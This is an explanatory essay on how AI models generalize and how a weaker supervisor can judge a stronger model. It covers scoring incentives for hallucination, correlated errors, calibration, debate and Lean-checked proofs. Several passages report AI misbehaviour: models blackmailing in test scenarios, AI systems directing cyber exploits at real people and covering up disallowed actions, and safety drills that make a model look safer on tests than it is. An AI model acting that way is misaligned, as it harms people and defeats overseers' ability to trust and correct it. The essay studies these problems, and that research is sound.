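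Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of a date therefore scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.6 points, and the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because a few added tests for hallucination can't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

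Human judgement may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference. A supervisor can therefore teach a student to sound sure without ever approving a false statement.

These arguments are mainly about incentives, and they don't show how much of today's hallucination comes from scoring. But a model may guess even when it can estimate how likely it is to be right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models can make this estimate fairly well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Where the estimate is usable, better scoring could encourage the model to express its doubt.

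### Learning only the lesson

A model can also generalize too little. Kutasov and colleagues first tried to stop blackmail by training Claude Sonnet 4 on generated scenarios much like the tests, in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical. In the training transcripts, of which there were about 10,000, the AI never did so. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then told the model that wrote the training answers to think carefully about ethics, and removed that instruction before training. The answers now explained why the AI declined, instead of just showing it do something else. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

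A very different set of examples did equally well with a twenty-eighth of that larger amount of data. In these examples, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour, where the drills had brought no improvement. Drilling can therefore make a model look safer on a test without making it much safer elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such drills, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

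The advice data doesn't prove that reasons made the difference. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, and this may have improved the answers in several ways at once. Without that step, the rate was 19%, so discussing dilemmas achieved little on its own. The two sets of drills give a clearer comparison, because the AI behaved well in both and the main difference was how much it reasoned about ethics.

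Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, the combination reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. But models trained this way gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", so they had learned some of the material as facts about a character called Claude without fully adopting it as their own.

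AI models still misbehave in serious ways. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents alone don't show that safety training generalized too narrowly, and Lindsey's team at Anthropic has been working to find their causes.

Training on 6,000 flawed programs can change a model's whole character, yet 10,000 examples of good behaviour barely affect its conduct in similar scenarios. This may be partly because the flawed programs are more surprising. A helpful model would rarely write insecure code on purpose, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the tests, so most of the good examples gave it little new information. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues found that the good examples reduced misbehaviour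 more when they put an instruction to be ruthless in front of them during training. A Bayesian would expect this, since behaving well despite orders to be ruthless is stronger evidence of good character.

### Which explanation would have foreseen these failures?

The account based on innate bias comes closest to predicting the CoinRun result. Under this account, the agent learns whichever rule is easier for its network, and running right was apparently easier than recognizing a coin. But nobody could have been sure of that beforehand. In the second maze the agent went by colour, although children and image networks usually go by shape when they learn the names of objects.

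A Bayesian agent that was unsure which goal was right could have picked up the coin on its way to the end. The real agent hardly ever went out of its way to get the coin, so either it had a strong prior for running right, or it never considered two goals. Statistical learning doesn't explain the agent's behavior much better. Coins and level ends always occurred together in training, and a learner that follows the most common pattern should have been slow to change when only 2% of the levels broke it.

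The Bayesian account is the most useful account of emergent misalignment. It would have predicted that the misalignment depends on whether the flawed code was requested for a class. A network's preferences before pretraining can't explain this because they include no concept of malice. Statistical learning could explain why bad code leads to other bad behaviour, if the two often occur together in pretraining text, but it has more trouble explaining why the class matters, since the programs were the same. However, a Bayesian would have had to measure how the model's prior groups kinds of behaviour together to predict the spread to other subjects, and Wang and colleagues found the toxic character only after the misalignment had been observed.

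Statistical learning theory is best at predicting hallucination, because the number of facts that appear only once in the training text lets developers estimate a minimum error rate in advance. It doesn't predict whether the model will sound confident. To predict that, a developer has to look at what the training rewards. A Bayesian student with no evidence about someone's birthday should be very unsure, but it will still name a date if the scoring rewards guesses.

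The drills are harder to judge. Statistical learning theory predicts that training on cases will help most with similar cases. This fits the poor audit results but not the success of the advice data, which looked nothing like the tests. A Bayesian can explain both, because a narrow rule such as "don't sabotage a rival AI" accounts for thousands of similar refusals but not for an answer that explains why deception is wrong in general. But a Bayesian could also have explained the opposite result by assuming a different prior, and critics made the same complaint about the word-learning experiments. To make a prediction, someone would have to measure, before training, which broader rules the model already gives a high probability.

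## When a model disagrees with its supervisor, how can the supervisor tell who is right?

A student that is more accurate than its supervisor will still be wrong in some of their disagreements. Suppose a supervisor answers 75% of a set of yes/no questions correctly and the student answers 90%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 30% of the questions, and the student is right on three quarters of those.

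Suppose another student copies half of the supervisor's errors and makes its own mistakes on 5% of the questions the supervisor gets right.

| | Independent errors | Half the supervisor's errors copied |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 67.5% | 71.25% |
| Only the student right | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| Only the supervisor right | 7.5% | 3.75% |
| Both wrong | 2.5% | 12.5% |

The copying student disagrees with the supervisor on about 16% of the questions and is right on about 77% of those, so the two students look equally trustworthy if the supervisor judges them only by their disputes. The copying student and the supervisor are both wrong on 12.5% of all the questions, and reviewing disagreements never reveals these errors. A supervisor who settled every dispute correctly would end up with 87.5% right answers with the copying student and 97.5% with the other student.

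### Checking a sample

The supervisor can most directly tell who is right by getting correct answers to some of the disputed questions, for example by asking an expert with more time or waiting to see what happens. If the supervisor checks 100 random disputes and the model is right in 77, the model is probably right in between about 69% and 85% of all their disputes. Four-year-olds do something similar when they believe the speaker who has named familiar objects correctly.

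But an average can hide the fact that the student might win every dispute about one kind of case and lose every dispute about another, so it helps to sort the disputes by kind and check some of each. The supervisor should also check some answers that it and the student agree on. In the illustration, about 15% of the agreed answers are wrong if the student copies, compared with under 4% if the errors are independent. A random sample of 100 agreed answers would usually be enough to distinguish the two.

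A weak judge without an answer key will underrate a better student. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one language model's answers to grade other models. Models less accurate than the grader got grades that were too high, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct. More accurate models got grades that were too low.

Checked answers can also help predict which of the supervisor's labels are right. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a filter to do this, and it generally worked better than choosing labels by the supervisor's confidence or by agreement between two supervisors.

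The main difficulty is that the cases people can check may differ from the ones they can't. Qin and colleagues' networks made no mistakes on familiar kinds of sentence even when they applied the wrong rule everywhere else. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether statements like "61 is larger than 72" were true. They then used it to pick out malicious computer commands. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it ranked a safe set of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 67%. These results suggest that training on easy questions can help with hard ones, but how much it helps depends on the model.

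### Do the student's answers fit together?

A supervisor who can't check an answer can still check whether it fits the model's other answers. If a model marks both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" as true, the supervisor can tell that at least one of those answers is wrong without doing the arithmetic.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this idea to pairs of models. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs of opposite claims, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, and these contradictions prove that the models share at least 6 errors. In the other 4, both models reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look just like correct ones.

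When the researchers tested 15 models on five sets of claims, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Contradictions could show that at least 11% were false without anyone knowing the correct answers. The check finds fewer errors as models become more consistent, so training a model never to contradict itself may remove the contradictions without correcting the errors.

Consistency can do more than expose errors. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used it to bring out what a pretrained model knows without any human labels. They looked for the set of labels with the highest score on this measure:

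score = α × predictability − number of contradictions

Predictability is high if the model can easily guess each label from all the others, and α sets how much that counts. The method works as follows:

1. Give a few examples random labels, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most probable, given the labels so far.
3. Fix any contradictions. For instance, two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct.
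4. Keep the change if it raises the score. Early in the search, sometimes keep a change that lowers it, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
5. Repeat, revising earlier labels where necessary, then fine-tune the model on the result.

A model trained this way judged maths solutions with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for a model trained on correct labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. The test most relevant to oversight was one that people do badly on. Shown two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five people identified the man's post 60% of the time. The model was right about 80% of the time, the same as when it was trained on correct labels.

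The researchers also trained a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 with this method. Another Anthropic model rated it about as highly overall as an assistant trained on the company's human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

However, consistent labels show only that the model is applying some concept, which may not be the one the supervisor had in mind. The same researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When asked which of two poems was better, the model matched that person's taste no better than chance, because its concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. That failure is harmless because it would be obvious to the person. A human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, would be harder to catch because its answers could be as consistent as an honest model's.

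Canavan and colleagues tested related methods on harder material, and the methods often picked up whatever stood out most to the model. Adding a statement that somebody agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy on maths solutions by more than 10 percentage points, while adding punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5. When the researchers used the methods to identify factually correct political statements, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. A supervisor without correct answers to check against might not notice these errors.

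They did not test Wen and colleagues' method, but they included one that takes less compute and produces similarly accurate labels. Their results show that a supervisor can't tell from good scores on ordinary tests whether the method has found the truth in a new setting, though consistency may still be useful.

Consistency still helps settle individual disputes. If the student changes its answer when the supervisor rewords the question or swaps the order of the options, its original answer deserves little weight. The automated-researcher study used this kind of consistency to help decide which labels to trust. The supervisor can apply the same test to its own answers.

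### Asking more models

Several models may side with the student against the supervisor because they are all making the same mistake. Kim and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

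Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a panel of models is worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. A panel of ten judges had a correlation of 0.206, so it was equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. The ten judges were five models, each used with two prompts, but changing the prompt style, model family or training seed did not remove the correlation.

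The researchers also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right 91–93% of the time on one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the panel of three was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. For comparison, the errors of the copying student and its supervisor in the opening illustration have a correlation of about 0.53.

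Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. A panel of eleven strong and weak judges was worth 3.8 independent ones, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three strong models from different companies reached 93.3%. Gorbett and colleagues explain why diversity may achieve so little. The chance that two judges are both wrong depends on their error rates as well as on the correlation:

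both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates. A judge that makes different mistakes is no help if it makes many more of them. When the researchers paired models from different families instead of the same one, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with one way of reading the models' internal activity. Yet the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading it, the share rose slightly.

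These experiments used models that different developers had trained separately. Students that learn from the same supervisor have another reason to share errors, so their agreement is even weaker evidence. When they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, which makes disagreement more informative.

### How sure is the student?

A student's confidence would be very useful if it were well *calibrated*, meaning that the student is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and so on. Suppose the supervisor is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent. If the student is 90% sure in a dispute, the odds in its favour are 0.9 × 0.25 to 0.1 × 0.75, or 3 to 1. If it is 99% sure, the odds are 33 to 1. If it is 60% sure, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the supervisor, even though the student is more accurate overall.

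Current models vary widely in how well calibrated they are. *ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), scores a model by the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome. A model that is 90% sure scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Someone who picked one of four options at random and stated 25% confidence would average 0.1875.

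In one test, 15 models answered 200 private questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 (lower is better), slightly ahead of a human volunteer who had a minute per question and scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Only someone who had been there could answer some of the questions, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. Models usually gave these the 25% confidence that suits a guess, so their confidence can reflect some gaps in their knowledge.

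A supervisor can't assume that models stating the same confidence are equally likely to be right. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models an easy quiz about charts. GPT-5.6-sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated almost the same confidence, 97.8%, but was right only 84.3% of the time. Fable 5 was underconfident, with 89.3% confidence and 97.1% accuracy.

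The results on harder work are more worrying. Sánchez also asked six leading models about financial documents mixed in with irrelevant ones. On the seven questions that required five linked look-ups, the models were right between 38% and 71% of the time. According to Sánchez, they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, so a supervisor could not use that confidence to spot errors on the kind of question where a warning would help most. The exact scores depend on a grading program that had some faults.

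Smaller models can be much more overconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that the models in its main comparison, which included the small Gemma-3-4B, stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy on a difficult ten-option test. The probabilities these models assigned to their answers were also too high, but by much less.

A model may contain better information about its reliability than its stated confidence conveys. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models that was almost unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The internal signal could help a supervisor who has access to a model's internal activity, but it would still need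 to be tested on the kind of question in dispute.

The supervisor can also read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing.

### Letting models argue

A supervisor who can't find the flaw in an answer may recognize it when someone else points it out. In *debate*, two models defend opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack.

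In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote the story, and a program checked whether each quotation was genuine, so the judges had some evidence they could trust.

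Debate is less reliable when there is no hidden text to quote. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges answer questions about a text only the debaters could see. On other tasks, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

A single critic can also help. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out bugs in code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it did this less often than the model alone. A critique is most useful when it gives the supervisor something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail.

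Debate may not expose a mistake that both debaters make. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that debate and unsupervised elicitation both search for answers that fit together well according to the pretrained model. In Bayesian terms, they draw out the model's prior. If two copies of a model share a misconception, neither is likely to challenge it.

### When a checker replaces the supervisor's judgement

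Mathematics offers the clearest case for accepting an answer that the supervisor could not have found and may not understand. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, whose formulas differ only in some minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but the proofs show that any method of calculating the permanent by addition and multiplication needs a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

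Both proofs come with versions written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this certifies them well beyond what mathematicians normally demand of a journal paper. Anthropic's version is 73,000 lines long and OpenAI's is 440,000.

Lean would reject a model's faulty proofs even if the model produced a hundred of them for every valid one, so a mathematician who doubts the result doesn't need to know how often these models are right or how confident they are. The case for the result also doesn't depend on two companies' models agreeing. Aaronson's first impression was that the two proofs use similar techniques, so without a checker their agreement would have been weaker evidence than it seemed.

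*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem is the one people meant. Somebody still has to confirm that the definitions are right and that no assumption is missing, but that is a much smaller job than following the whole argument.

Even without a program like Lean, checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Aaronson describes a new algorithm for a classic problem, connecting every point in a network using links with the smallest total weight. AI supplied the main ideas, and three computer scientists then verified and simplified them.

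Most supervision falls short of this. A test can show that a program fails, but passing a thousand tests doesn't prove that it will never fail. Developers can formally prove that a program meets a specification, but someone has to write the specification, and "safe to run" is hard to define completely. The more of a task people can state precisely, the less they have to rely on the judgement of the supervisor or the student.

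### Questions of value

Suppose a supervisor thinks a reply to a grieving customer is too blunt, while the student rates it the best of several. They may disagree partly about facts, such as whether the customer would understand a gentler version. The supervisor can look for evidence about that, but no checker can settle how much bluntness is acceptable.

A student model may be better than an individual supervisor at predicting what people in general prefer. Wen and colleagues tested how often models picked the chatbot answer that a majority of four people judged more helpful and harmless. The model trained without human labels did so 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on labels from single individuals. If the aim is to please most users, this gives a supervisor some reason to listen when the model disagrees. It doesn't show that the majority is right, and it is irrelevant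 if the aim is to please one person with particular tastes.

The student's confidence doesn't help here either. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements and hoped to see high confidence only on the maths. Every method they tested that lacked directly relevant labels produced about as much confidence on the political judgements as on the maths. A student's good record on factual questions is therefore a poor reason to defer to it on questions of value.

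### What to do about gaps and errors

Where the teaching has a gap, the supervisor has no answer to compare with the student's. It should mark these cases as unknown instead of guessing, and make clear to the student that a missing label is not evidence of anything. Training several students from different random starting points can help find gaps, because the students may fill the same gap differently. But agreement between students doesn't prove that there is no gap. With one set of examples, all 50 of Qin and colleagues' networks failed to learn the right rule. The supervisor needs correct answers to at least a few cases in the gap before it relies on the student.

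Random errors are the easiest to deal with. The supervisor can judge a disputed case again without looking at the earlier label or the student's answer. If it is wrong 25% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three fresh judgements will be wrong about 16% of the time. Deferring to the student also makes most sense when the supervisor's errors are random, since a student trained on many similar cases has already averaged out much of the noise.

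If the supervisor's error is systematic, judging the case again won't help, because the supervisor will probably repeat the error. More labels of the same kind can teach the student to copy it. The supervisor should instead look for evidence that doesn't depend on its own judgement, such as a formal check, an experiment or an expert who works differently. It should check answers on which it and the student agree as well as those on which they disagree. Once it finds a pattern of errors, it should correct or remove the affected labels before training the student again.

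A supervisor can find out whether its errors are random or systematic by judging the same cases several times and comparing its verdicts with a few known correct answers. If its verdict on the same case keeps changing, much of the error is random. If it gives the same wrong verdict each time, the error is systematic, and the supervisor should not treat its own certainty as a reason to overrule the student.
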